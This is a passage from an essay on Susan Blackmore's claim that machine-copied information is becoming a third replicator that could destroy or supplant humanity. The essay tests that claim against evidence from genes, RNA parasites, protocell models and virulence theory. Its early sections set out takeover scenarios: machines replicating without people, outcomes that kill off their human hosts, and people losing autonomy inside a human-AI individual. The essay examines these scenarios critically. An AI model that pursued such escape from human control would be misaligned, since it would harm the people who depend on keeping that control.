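# Are new replicators dangerous to their creators? The argument about machines and the evidence from genes and culture

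## What a replicator is and why a new one might be dangerous

In evolutionary theory, a replicator is information that organisms, people or machines copy, with variations that affect how often they copy it again. Genes are the standard example. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term in 1976 because he thought natural selection could work on more than DNA. He proposed human culture as a second case, since tunes, recipes and ideas pass from person to person, change on the way, and spread or die out. In *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, a chapter written in 2007 for a NASA volume on culture in the cosmos, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) argued that human technology is giving rise to a third replicator. She also argued that every new replicator endangers the creatures that made it possible, and that humanity might not survive this one. She has held to the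 idea since, and in *Tremes* she lists her talks and articles on it from 2008 to September 2023.

### Copying and selection

The word "replicator" is slightly misleading because, as Blackmore remarks, it suggests a thing that does the copying. A replicator is the original from which something else makes copies. Some critics took Dawkins to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start replicating on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), no biologist ever held that view; genes need a great deal of molecular machinery to be copied. A replicator's host is the organism, person or machine whose activity copies it. For example, an oak hosts its genes, a singer hosts a song, and a server hosts the files on it.

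Dawkins also used the word "vehicle" for something that replicators build and that helps them increase by dealing with the environment. An animal is both a vehicle and a host for its genes. A printed book is at most a vehicle, because the printer makes more copies if it sells, but the book itself copies nothing. Blackmore's argument depends on vehicles becoming hosts, so the two ideas need to stay distinct.

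Evolution requires more than copying. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). In a 1985 restatement, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he called the three together necessary and sufficient.

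Fitness here is the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves. It does not measure whether the variant is good for people. Even a small difference in fitness can be enough for a new variant to take over. Suppose that one copy in a thousand is of a new variant, which leaves 10 per cent more copies in each round than the old one. The ratio of new to old starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every round, so the new variant is in the majority after 73 rounds. That takes about eighteen centuries if a round is a human generation of 25 years, but only about ten weeks if a round is a day.

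Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents, and philosophers of biology disagree over whether selection needs anything as exact as a replicator. Dawkins held that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other accounts that require only reproduction. This disagreement need not weaken the argument about machines. If Dawkins's critics are right, things that reproduce inexactly can evolve too, and machine information has one fewer condition to meet.

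Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, named three qualities that make some replicators more successful than others: longevity, fecundity (how many copies a replicator leaves) and copying-fidelity. The longevity of any single copy matters less than fecundity. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would last only as long as he did, and the one in his songbook probably not much longer, but he expected copies to be around for centuries. One could gauge a popular tune's fecundity by the number of people whistling it in the street. He admitted he was less sure about fidelity, because people alter ideas as they pass them on.

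"Auld Lang Syne" was a better example than Dawkins had realised. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins's explanation, in a note he added in 1989, is that children learn the words by ear on New Year's Eve. The "s" and "k" of "sake" are easy to hear in a roomful of voices, so one person singing the wrong words is easier to make out than nineteen singing the right ones, and a child who is unsure picks up the error. This meets all of Lewontin's conditions, because there are two wordings, children repeat what they hear, and more of them pick up one wording than the other. The error spreads even though it doesn't benefit the singers. The explanation is still a guess. Dawkins proposed testing it by having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" to find out whether the extra "s" would spread.

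Dawkins and Blackmore both call replicators "selfish" because they multiply when conditions allow, regardless of the effect on anything else. The word is a figure of speech, as Dawkins insisted. Saying that genes try to increase their numbers is shorthand for saying that the genes whose effects happen to increase their numbers are the ones whose effects we still see. Blackmore likewise denies that replicators have plans, desires or intentions.

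A selfish replicator need not harm its hosts or make them selfish. In her encyclopedia article *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2024) points out that competition among genes has produced cooperative and altruistic animals, and that a piece of culture may spread because it benefits people. Calling a replicator selfish means that harm to its host limits its spread only to the extent that the harm reduces copying. Dawkins used celibacy as an example. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but the habit could spread among priests if unmarried priests had more time to teach it to boys.

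### Three layers of copying

Blackmore begins with genes, which built plants and animals as their vehicles. Then one of those animals, an upright ape, became able to imitate. Its sounds, skills and habits passed from one individual to another with variation, and some spread more than others, so culture became a second replicator with humans as its hosts. Dawkins had called items of culture "memes", though many researchers in cultural evolution deny that they are replicators. In Blackmore's account, the same step is happening again. People made writing, presses, recordings and networks to store and spread culture, and these products are turning into copying machinery for a third kind of information. A new-replicator transition is the step at which the products of one replicator become the copying machinery for another.

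Blackmore called the third replicator "temes", for technological memes. She later changed the name to "tremes" because people could not spell "temes", as she explains in *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*. Here, the plainer term "machine replicator" means information that machines copy, vary and select without people doing any of the three.

That definition follows the test Blackmore (2009) set in *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines*, her answer to the website Edge's annual question. She wrote that a new replicator has truly arrived once machines do the copying, the varying and the selecting. A printing press does only the copying. Writers do the varying when they combine words in new ways, and buyers, readers and publishers do the selecting. Mobile phones store and transmit information, and people do the rest. Blackmore thought search engines were the important change because they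 were starting to take over the selecting, which people had done by deciding what was worth looking at.

Blackmore's test is clearer than her verdict on whether the third replicator had arrived. In the same answer, she said it was "here now" but conceded that humans still did most of the selecting on the internet. About a year later, in *Temes*, she again granted that people did most of the varying and selecting, and told a commenter that the crucial step would come when artificial systems searched for information for their own purposes. By her own standard, then, the third replicator was still emerging.

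She also describes a further threshold, which is easy to confuse with the test. Machines might copy, vary and select information entirely by themselves and still depend on people to build the hardware and run the power stations. In the Edge answer, the step that "will change everything" comes when the machines become self-replicating, with their own power supplies and the ability to repair themselves. She wrote that people would be dispensable only at that point.

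### Four premises and six outcomes

Blackmore guesses that each new level of replicator marks a danger point, where the new replicator may fail, wipe out the level below it, or wipe out every earlier level. She compares the new replicator to a parasite in a new host. Culture could have failed to take hold if the ability to imitate had harmed its owners more than it helped them, so that individuals without it won out. It could also have killed its hosts by exhausting their resources, spreading lethal behaviour, or changing their bodies for the worse. She thinks the bodily changes came close to killing them, since large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous in a species that walks upright. Her own theory is that culture drove the brain's growth, while conventional theories credit advantages to human genes. If the host and the new replicator get past the danger point, they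 adapt to each other and both persist.

She does not set her case for the third replicator out in premises, but four claims carry it:

1. Information in machines will evolve without people.
2. It will evolve faster than people can respond.
3. Its spread does not depend on human welfare.
4. People cannot restrain it.

Her claim about autonomy is a prediction that her test will be met. In 2007 she thought there might soon be self-repairing computer systems, self-maintaining power stations and artificial systems that choose which technology to build.

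Dawkins wrote that cultural change leaves "the old gene panting far behind", and Blackmore (2017) later wrote in *Replicator Power* that artificial intelligences are "evolving far faster than we did". Her claim may well be true, but it compares machines with the evolution of the human species, which took millions of years. People respond to a new technology with repairs, boycotts and laws rather than by evolving, so premise 2 needs a comparison with the speed of those responses.

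By her own account, premise 3 holds only once machines can replicate themselves. After that, she writes in her Edge answer, whether people live or die "will be of no consequence for their further evolution". Until then, the machine replicator needs people to be alive, but not necessarily happy.

Blackmore is firmest in arguing that people cannot restrain a new replicator. She writes that a species that lets culture loose has no insight into what it has done until "it is too late to take it back". When a commenter asked whether people might direct the process, she replied that they can affect a vast dynamic system from the inside but never control it. In *The Next Replicator*, Blackmore (2015) adds a different reason, that people want what the machines give them too much to hold on to their independence. Dawkins, from whom she takes the whole framework, drew the opposite conclusion about genes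 and culture, ending his chapter with the claim that "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". He argued that people, unlike replicators, have foresight, so they can see the long-term harm of what is spreading and agree to act against it.

Blackmore lists six things that might happen if a third replicator takes hold. The list is openly speculative. It is part of an equation for the number of civilisations able to communicate with Earth, and she says nobody knows how to assess the equation's fractions. The outcomes and survivors in the table below are hers, and the last column gives the premises each outcome requires.

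| Outcome | Replicators left | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The third replicator destroys all life, culture and itself | None | 1, 3 (for a time), 4 |
| 2. It kills its human hosts and their culture; other life survives | Genes | 1, 3 (for a time), 4 |
| 3. It destroys life and culture but survives | Machine replicator | 1, 3 (permanently), 4 |
| 4. All three coevolve and persist | All three | 1 |
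| 5. Human beings and machines merge | Genes, with culture and machine information combined | 1; also 4 if people do not want the merger |
| 6. A fourth replicator emerges from the third | Unknown | 1 |

Premise 1 appears in every row because each outcome starts from a third replicator that already exists. But the harm in the first two rows does not really depend on it. Blackmore lists overuse of resources, drastic climate change, and nuclear or other accidents as the causes of total destruction, and people could cause all of these with technology that they still copy, vary and select themselves. She also counts present damage to the climate as a sign of the danger. That damage would be evidence about a machine replicator in particular only if someone showed that machine evolution adds to the damage people would do anyway.

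The entries for premise 3 differ because in the first two outcomes the third replicator dies along with its hosts. It depended on them to survive, but copying remained advantageous while the damage built up. Outcome 3 requires much more, because machines would have to mine, manufacture, generate power and make repairs indefinitely with nobody alive to help, which is the self-replication threshold from the Edge answer. Blackmore thinks outcome 2 is perhaps more likely on Earth than outcome 1, since bacteria and insects are hard to kill off.

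The column leaves out speed, which supports premise 4 because people cannot restrain machine information if it changes faster than they can react. But a slow process can also run out of control if people like its products too much to stop, as she suggested in 2015, and a fast one may be harmless if somebody can switch it off.

The remaining outcomes depend on far fewer premises. Coexistence requires only that a third replicator exist, and it becomes more likely if any of the other premises is false. Blackmore says we can't judge how stable such a system would be, because all three replicators have shared the planet for so short a time. The fourth replicator is her guess about machine cultures that copy themselves to other planets and compete there, and it implies nothing about what happens to the people left on Earth. In support of the merger, she cites neural implants and, in 2015, the mitochondrion,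 which was a free-living cell until a larger cell absorbed it and has supplied its host with energy ever since. She notes that both cells benefited, though the mitochondrion gave up living independently.

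## What happened to older replicators in earlier evolutionary transitions

Blackmore believes that every new replicator endangers the ones before it. If so, the history of life should show signs of this, because both the material of heredity and the units that carry it have changed several times. There is no confirmed case of a new replicator wiping out the creatures that made it possible. Older replicators usually lost their independence or some of their functions, and organisms went on copying them. But biologists have had to reconstruct much of this history, and any lineage that a new replicator destroyed would have left no descendants to study.

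### Genetic takeover

The closest parallel in biology to Blackmore's fear is what the Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith called genetic takeover. He proposed that the first genetic material was not a nucleic acid (the family of molecules that includes DNA and RNA), and that nucleic acids later displaced it. He was trying to solve a puzzle that became clear in the 1960s. In modern cells, nucleic acids store the information and proteins do most of the chemical work, and a cell needs each to make the other. Life can hardly have started that way, so something simpler must have come first.

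His candidate was clay, according to the 2022 review *Clays and the Origin of Life*. As a crystal grows, dissolved material settles on its surface in the pattern of the layer beneath, so the crystal can copy its own irregularities. The 2017 review *The Origin of Life* summarises a version in which clays passed on patterns by dissolving and re-forming, and their surfaces acted as templates for organic molecules. Those molecules eventually separated from the clay and carried on without it.

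The clay account is a hypothesis, and *The Origin of Life* presents it alongside rival accounts in which the first step was RNA or a self-sustaining network of chemical reactions. It still has defenders, and *Origin of the Genetic Code* (2019) argues that iron-rich clays were the first replicators and that RNA took over from them. But every known organism uses nucleic acids, so the case for clay rests on chemical arguments rather than on any surviving example.

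The change from RNA to DNA has better support. Viruses with RNA genomes show that RNA can store hereditary information, and folded RNA molecules can also speed up chemical reactions, so one kind of molecule could once have done both jobs. *Viruses in astrobiology* reports that many scientists accept that there was such a stage, though other molecules may have preceded RNA. The takeover left no direct record. In a 2015 computer simulation described in *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*, one genetic material replaced another that was already dominant. This makes the change plausible but doesn't establish when or how it happened.

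RNA lost one role, the long-term storage of a cell's genes, but it didn't disappear. Cells still use it to carry working copies of genes to ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, and ribosomes are themselves largely RNA. Influenza viruses and coronaviruses still have RNA genomes.

RNA's information may have survived the move to DNA. An enzyme can copy an RNA sequence into DNA letter by letter, as HIV's does when the virus infects a cell. If early cells moved their genes to DNA in a similar way, the old replicators survived in a new material. Clay's information would have been lost, because there is no known way to turn the irregularities of a crystal into a sequence of nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA.

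The roboticist Hans Moravec applied Cairns-Smith's idea to machines in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines, which he thought of as humanity's descendants, to take over human culture and carry it on without human bodies. In his forecast, culture survives in a new material, as genes did when they moved from RNA to DNA, while human genes are replaced, as the clay was in Cairns-Smith's hypothesis. The comparison shows how this could happen but gives no reason to think it likely, because the clay hypothesis is itself unconfirmed. A takeover is also demanding, because the new material has to do the old one's work before the old one can go, or the organism dies. For machines, that condition is the self-replication threshold in Blackmore's argument.

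### Parasitic copies and compartments

Biologists can observe a different danger in the laboratory. When replicators share a copying enzyme, variants appear that use the enzyme without helping to make it. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* (2016) argues that this will happen in any system where the supply of something like an enzyme limits copying. The variants are likely to end up as molecules that consist only of the signals the enzyme recognises.

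In the 1960s, the American biologist Sol Spiegelman came close to producing one. His group mixed RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with the virus's replicase (the enzyme that copies its RNA) and the building blocks of RNA. They let the RNA multiply, moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated the process. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the stretch that the replicase recognises, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. The 2026 review *Protein engineering* reports that the shortened molecule multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor.

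The RNA could lose its genes and still be copied because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA was not replicating itself. If it had needed to encode its own replicase, the short copies would have crowded out the only molecules that could make the enzyme, and copying would have stopped.

Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution of reproducers and replicators at the origin of life*, worked out when such a collapse occurs. Their model has two kinds of genetic element in a well-mixed pool. Autonomous elements copy their own kind and also the parasites, which give nothing back. Write A for the number of autonomous elements and S for the amount of resource available. The autonomous elements and the parasites have copying rates r_A and r_N, and they break down at rates d_A and d_N. For each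 autonomous element, the growth rate is r_A × S × A − d_A. For each parasite, it is r_N × S × A − d_N. The autonomous elements hold steady when S × A equals d_A / r_A, and substituting that into the parasites' growth rate shows that the parasites increase whenever

r_N / r_A > d_N / d_A.

The parasites then use up resources until the autonomous elements can no longer replace themselves. The autonomous elements die out, and the parasites follow because nothing is left to copy them. If both kinds break down at the same rate, this happens whenever the parasites are copied faster, even slightly.

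How readily parasites arise may depend on the enzyme. Qβ replicase makes short, fast-copying RNAs within minutes, even in a tube that starts with no RNA. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex* found that the replicase of a related virus, MS2, made none in 75 minutes under the same conditions.

Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan used Qβ replicase to study RNA that does have to encode its own enzyme. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020), Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues started with copies of a single "host" RNA, about 2,040 nucleotides long, that encoded the catalytic part of the replicase. They enclosed the copies, along with the bacterial machinery for making proteins, in water droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in oil. In each of 120 rounds, they kept the droplets at 37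 °C for five hours, replaced 80 per cent of them with new droplets containing fresh machinery, and stirred the mixture hard so that droplets fused and split.

Parasites appeared within two rounds. They were about 220 nucleotides long and had lost the replicase gene. In a single well-mixed tube, they could have driven the host extinct. But a parasite in a droplet can use only the replicase in that droplet, so host RNA kept multiplying in droplets without parasites, and the next mixing spread it to others. For about 35 rounds, the two populations rose and fell fairly regularly, with the parasites more abundant. Then the hosts acquired mutations that made their replicase worse at copying the parasite.

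Furubayashi and colleagues checked the effect by mixing hosts and parasites in equal amounts. The original host less than doubled, while a parasite from round 13 multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold when mixed with the same parasite. The parasites evolved too, and new forms of about 1,070 and 510 nucleotides appeared late in the experiment.

Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the experiment to 240 rounds. By the end, three host lineages and two parasite lineages had coexisted fairly stably for about 50 rounds. The replicase of one host copied all the other RNAs. The original host lineage had gone, replaced by its own descendants. Two further runs, which started from the mixture at round 76, also ended with hosts and parasites coexisting, even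 though they accumulated different mutations. However, when the researchers put one representative of each lineage into fresh droplets, one of the hosts soon died out, while the other four RNAs lasted for at least 22 rounds.

In these experiments, people supplied the protein-making machinery, made the droplets and did the mixing. *RNA World Modeling* (2022) acknowledges that nobody has yet shown RNA evolving from realistic raw materials without enzymes or similar support. The experiments are still good evidence that a parasite capable of destroying a well-mixed system can persist for a long time in a system divided into small groups without destroying it.

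### From parasite to partner

Eugene Koonin, an evolutionary biologist at the US National Library of Medicine, uses the same reasoning in *The first major transition* (2026) to explain how cells got their genes. He thinks that life began with protocells, membrane-bound compartments with a simple metabolism that could grow and divide but had no genes. Replicators then appeared inside them. At first, these may have been purely selfish elements, and selection favoured those that copied themselves fastest. Later they became partners of the protocell, and selection began to act on the two together.

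Koonin calls protocells and cells "reproducers" to distinguish them from replicators. A dividing cell passes on its membrane and contents as well as its genes, whereas a virus passes on little more than its genetic sequence. Every cell alive today combines a reproducer with replicators. In *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?*, Koonin and Krupovic (2026) argue that no lineage has crossed from one category to the other in more than four billion years.

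The case of protocells and their replicators is the closest biological parallel to Blackmore's danger point. The protocells' chemistry made replicators possible, and the replicators could have ruined the protocells. In 2023, Babajanyan, Koonin and colleagues modelled the conditions under which this did not happen.

In the model, protocells with and without replicators compete for a fixed supply of resources. A protocell takes in at most one unit per round, uses 0.3 units to stay alive, and tries to divide once it has stored five. If it has no replicators, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise dies. Replicators use up some of the protocell's resources whenever they multiply. Some of them are parasites, but others improve the protocell's chance of dividing. If half the replicators in a protocell are helpful, its success rate rises to 90 per cent, and if two-thirds or more are helpful,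 it always succeeds.

The outcome depended on how fast the replicators multiplied compared with the protocells. In one set of simulations, parasites copied 100 times as fast as the helpful elements. When each protocell had only one copying or breakdown event per round, parasites surged at first, but protocells with only helpful elements then took over. With 15 events per round, parasites multiplied too quickly for such protocells to emerge, and all the replicators died out, leaving only empty protocells.

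Protocells got rid of parasites by dividing their contents unevenly. Suppose that a protocell contains nine helpful elements and nine parasites, and that when it divides, a given daughter is equally likely to receive any number of each from zero to nine. The daughter has a 10 per cent chance of getting no parasites and an 80 per cent chance of getting at least two helpful elements, the minimum for copying. The chance of both is 8 per cent, which is enough for selection to act on. An exactly even division would leave parasites in both daughters.

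In their model, Babajanyan and colleagues assume that some replicators helped the protocell, and they suggest that these were short RNAs that sped up its chemistry. In a version where the helpful elements could not copy themselves and the replicators gave no help, protocells with replicators always lost, so even in theory a partnership was far from inevitable.

It also took a large number of protocells, most of which could fail without ending the process. Protocells with runaway replicators lost out to the others, so no replicator had to limit its own copying for its protocell's benefit. Blackmore is worried about one species on one planet, so people can't count on competition among many such species to restrain a new replicator, though they might restrain it by other means.

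### What absorbed units lose

Koonin's title refers to a theory from the 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In a major transition, units that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit, or living things begin to pass on information in a new way. Examples include separate genes joining to form chromosomes, single cells giving rise to animals and plants, solitary insects forming colonies, and the origin of human language. Szathmáry has since co-written a paper on AI that evolves, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* discusses whether such AI would be another major transition.

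The best-known merger produced the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi. Two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed an association that eventually became a single organism. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) stresses how unequal the result was. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genome. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Some of the missing genes moved to the nucleus, which still copies them, and others disappeared.

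Although the bacterium's descendants have almost no independence left, most animal and plant cells contain many of them. Measured by fitness, the bacterium is one of the great successes in the history of life.

The theory of major transitions uses one name for two kinds of change, and arguments about machines tend to merge them, though either can occur without the other. One is a new kind of replicator, such as DNA or (in Blackmore's view) culture, which is a new way of storing and copying information. The other is a new level of individual, which is a larger unit built from things that used to reproduce separately.

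| Change | New kind of replicator? | New level of individual? | Fate of the older replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay to nucleic acids (hypothesis) | Yes | No | Disappeared |
| RNA to DNA in cells | Yes, though the information may have carried over | No | RNA has other work in cells and still forms the genomes of many viruses |
| Protocells acquiring genes (model) | Yes | Yes | None existed before; the protocells became cells |
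| Bacterium becoming the mitochondrion | No | Yes | Some genes stayed, some moved to the nucleus, some disappeared |
| Single cells forming animals and plants | No | Yes | Every new organism inherits the genes, but most body cells leave no descendants beyond it |

Blackmore's new-replicator transition belongs with the changes marked "yes" in the second column. The mitochondrion, which she uses as a precedent for a merger of people and machines, is not one of them, because both of the cells that merged already had genes made of DNA. Their history shows how a partner can lose its independence, but it is poor evidence of what a new kind of replicator does to an old one.

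Rainey also describes transmissible cancers, in which an animal's own cells gave rise to something that harms its kind. The cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish each began in one animal and now spread between animals, mutating and evolving as separate lineages. But they use DNA just as their hosts do, so each is a new lineage with an old kind of replicator. They have not always been ruinous for the species either, since the dog tumour has been spreading for thousands of years and dogs remain numerous.

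### A joint individual of people and AI

Rainey, who works at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, thinks people and AI could form a new level of individual. He and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier proposed this in a 2025 opinion piece in the journal PNAS. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening of that piece. Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system spread throughout society that doesn't reproduce but lasts because economic and other competition favours systems that fit in well and coordinate people. It would learn from people and shape them in return.

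*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes early signs that people and AI could become a single individual: AI influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. In that individual, people would provide energy and reproduction, as mitochondria provide energy in a cell, while AI would handle the information, as the nucleus does.

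However, reliance alone doesn't make two things a single individual. People rely on farming and writing, but a farmer and a field are not a single organism. Rainey (2026) argues that the combination of human and AI would also have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits as a unit. These are Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, applied to the pair.

An AI system that never reproduces can't meet the Darwinian conditions by itself. Rainey puts today's large language models in this group because companies retrain and update them, so improvements build up without parents or offspring. Such systems could still affect human evolution by changing which people do well. But unless the human–AI combination reproduces, it is not a new individual in the full Darwinian sense, and the persistent system described in the 2025 article does not qualify as one.

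AI systems that do reproduce and evolve might instead form partnerships with people, as two species do in a symbiosis. If their interests diverged from ours, the partnership would need some way to prevent or punish exploitation. Rainey's clearest candidate for a new individual is a different arrangement, first described in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023). If each child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, including what those systems had learned, a family's combination of people and AI would have descendants, and combinations that did better could leave more of them.

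He notes that parents already pass on devices, subscriptions and data. At present this is very weak heredity. A child who takes over a parent's account gets its settings and history, but many other families use the same underlying model, and the company that runs it keeps replacing it. Selection needs differences between families to last for generations. Selection would also be slow, because each round would take a human generation.

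Companies might make such a transition sooner because it wouldn't require a new generation of children, which makes them the more realistic of Rainey's examples. Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods in a form that its owners could copy to a new site with new staff. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the combinations that spread most reliably. He expects such companies to choose and keep workers who comply with the AI's routines.

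Rainey's proposal is one of several about humans merging into larger organisms. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, a 2023 introduction to a set of papers on the subject, calls work on what such organisms would be like more speculative than the other research it covers. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, says that natural selection could act on a human–AI combination that had no mind of its own. People could also come to think in close partnership with AI without forming a new unit of selection. So heavier use of AI is not, by itself, evidence for either.

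If people and AI together became a unit of selection, having created the AI would give people no special protection. Rainey argues that the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition of this sort, and that control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate the whole. Hochberg, however, calls the prospect "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable organisms. But a stable whole is not necessarily good for its parts. People would survive in such a combination because it would depend on them, though they might no longer be able to live outside it.

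## When a replicator harms the host that copies it

Blackmore's third premise is that a replicator can spread regardless of its hosts' welfare. Biologists have studied this for decades in parasites. Parasites need their hosts, but many injure, sterilise or kill them. Virulence is the harm a replicator does to its host's survival or reproduction.

Blackmore extends her comparison with parasites by citing evidence that diseases are more dangerous when they pass between unrelated hosts than from parent to offspring. She suggests that culture may likewise have become riskier as people learned more from peers and less from parents. The evidence on disease is good, with some exceptions.

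### Why the route of transmission matters

Suppose a parasite spreads only by vertical transmission, from parent to offspring. It infects all of its host's offspring, but infected hosts leave 95 offspring for every 100 that uninfected hosts leave. The ratio of infected to uninfected hosts falls by 5 per cent each generation. If half the population starts infected, about 0.6 per cent is infected after 100 generations. Even a harmless parasite of this kind declines if some offspring escape infection.

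Horizontal transmission, between hosts that are not parent and offspring, can make up the loss. Biologists measure a parasite's success by R0, the average number of new infections that one infection produces when all other hosts are susceptible. Huisman, Bernhard and Igler, in *Should I stay or should I go*, give a version that counts both routes:

R0 = (βN + λ − k) / (μ + α)

Here β is the transmission rate, N is the number of susceptible hosts, and λ and μ are the rates at which uninfected hosts reproduce and die. Infection lowers the reproduction rate by k and raises the death rate by α. In a host population of steady size, births balance deaths, so λ equals μ, and R0 is above 1 whenever

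βN > k + α.

Without horizontal transmission, the left side is zero, and a parasite that does any harm dies out. A parasite that spreads horizontally can persist however much harm it does, as long as it reaches new hosts fast enough.

Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) write in *The adaptive evolution of virulence* that parasites that pass only from parent to offspring should be very rare, and that almost all parasites that pass this way also spread horizontally, to other hosts. They note that a parasite that passes only to offspring may last longer if it protects its host against a different parasite that spreads horizontally.

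Some parasites that pass from parent to offspring persist by harming hosts that would not have passed them on. Insects transmit the bacterium *Wolbachia* through their eggs but not their sperm, so males cannot pass it on. Some strains kill male embryos, which can leave more food for their infected sisters. Others alter the sperm of infected males so that the eggs of uninfected females die. In both cases, the bacterium spreads through a family line while reducing the number of offspring the insects produce.

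### The level of harm that spreads best

A harmful strain of a parasite displaces a mild one if it causes more new infections, whatever this does to the hosts later. Biologists once expected parasites to become harmless in time, because killing the host seemed bad for the parasite in the long run. According to *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*, researchers began to challenge this view in the middle of the twentieth century, when they started to consider competition among strains of the same parasite.

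The epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May built the standard model on this idea. For a parasite that spreads only horizontally,

R0 = βN / (μ + γ + α),

where γ is the rate at which hosts recover. The denominator is the rate at which infections end, through natural death, recovery or death from the disease. If virulence brought the parasite no benefit, the best value of α would be zero. The model assumes a trade-off: a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host is more infectious but also does more damage.

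The outcome depends on the shape of that trade-off. Take β = c√α, where c is a constant, so that quadrupling the virulence only doubles the transmission rate. Then

R0 = cN√α / (μ + γ + α).

Differentiating with respect to α and setting the result to zero gives μ + γ + α = 2α, so R0 is highest when

α = μ + γ.

At that point, the disease kills half of the hosts it infects, and the other half recover or die naturally. The host would do best with α at zero, but the calculation doesn't count harm to the host. In this model, a strain that kills 9 per cent of infected hosts and one that kills 91 per cent each produce about 57 per cent as many new infections as the best strain. The best virulence for the disease rises if hosts recover faster, because killing a host then cuts short an infection that would soon have ended anyway.

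If the trade-off is linear (β = cα), R0 keeps rising with α, so there is no such optimum and selection favours ever greater virulence. Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, complain that researchers have rarely noted that the optimum depends on the shape of the trade-off, or tested that shape with data.

The equation also leaves out the host's reproduction, so a parasite that spreads only horizontally loses nothing by sterilising its host. *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects water fleas, does roughly this. It suppresses its host's reproduction and uses the resources to make its own spores, which escape only when the host dies. *The evolution and expression of virulence* (Ebert and Bull, 2008) describes an experiment in which researchers counted the spores in each dead water flea. Hosts that had lived for an intermediate time after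 infection contained the most spores, but the experiment couldn't establish that the trade-off in the standard model had produced this optimum.

Harm that comes late also does little to limit a parasite's spread. Without treatment, HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but deaths peak about ten years after infection. Ebert and Bull (2003) cite indirect evidence that most of the transmission that matters to the epidemic happens within months of infection. Other harm is accidental. Polio virus lives in the gut, where more than 99 per cent of infections cause no symptoms, and paralysis follows when it enters the nervous system. A replicator can therefore do serious damage that neither helps nor hinders its spread, and selection on the replicator will do little to reduce that damage.

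Blackmore is concerned about a replicator that has only just appeared, and a parasite's effects are hardest to predict in a new host. The parasite's genes evolved under other conditions, so Ebert and Bull conclude in the 2008 chapter that evolutionary principles don't predict how virulent a new disease will be. In experiments, parasites have mostly done less harm to unfamiliar hosts than to their usual ones, though they have occasionally done severe harm. New diseases seem worse than they are partly because nobody notices the harmless ones.

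A new parasite that does take hold may become more virulent at first. While susceptible hosts are plentiful, the fastest-growing strain becomes the most common, even if each infection is short. Infections grow at the rate βN − (μ + γ + α). With the same square-root curve, this rate is highest when α = (cN/2)², which equals R0² × (μ + γ), where R0 is the highest value that any strain can reach. If R0 is 3, the virulence that spreads fastest early on is nine times the later optimum, and the disease kills 90 per cent of infected hosts instead of half. *Transient virulence of emerging pathogens* (Bolker, Nanda and Shah, 2009) uses the same reasoning to explain why virulence might peak near the start of an epidemic. The experiments that Huisman and colleagues review, on viruses that infect bacteria, fit the prediction. Viruses that always kill their hosts did better early in an epidemic, and those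 that can lie dormant in the host's DNA took over as uninfected bacteria ran out.

### Experiments on transmission and virulence

In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested how the way a virus spreads affects the harm it does, using a virus that infects bacteria without killing them. When the virus could spread only through the division of infected bacteria, variants that did little harm prevailed. More harmful variants fared better when the virus could spread by infecting other bacteria.

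Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, made a finer comparison using the virus f1, which weakens bacteria but does not kill them. They alternated periods in which the virus could spread only vertically with episodes in which it had to infect new hosts. The vertical periods were eight times as long in one treatment as in the other. The virus lines with shorter vertical periods, and so more frequent horizontal transmission, evolved to produce more virus and harm the bacteria more.

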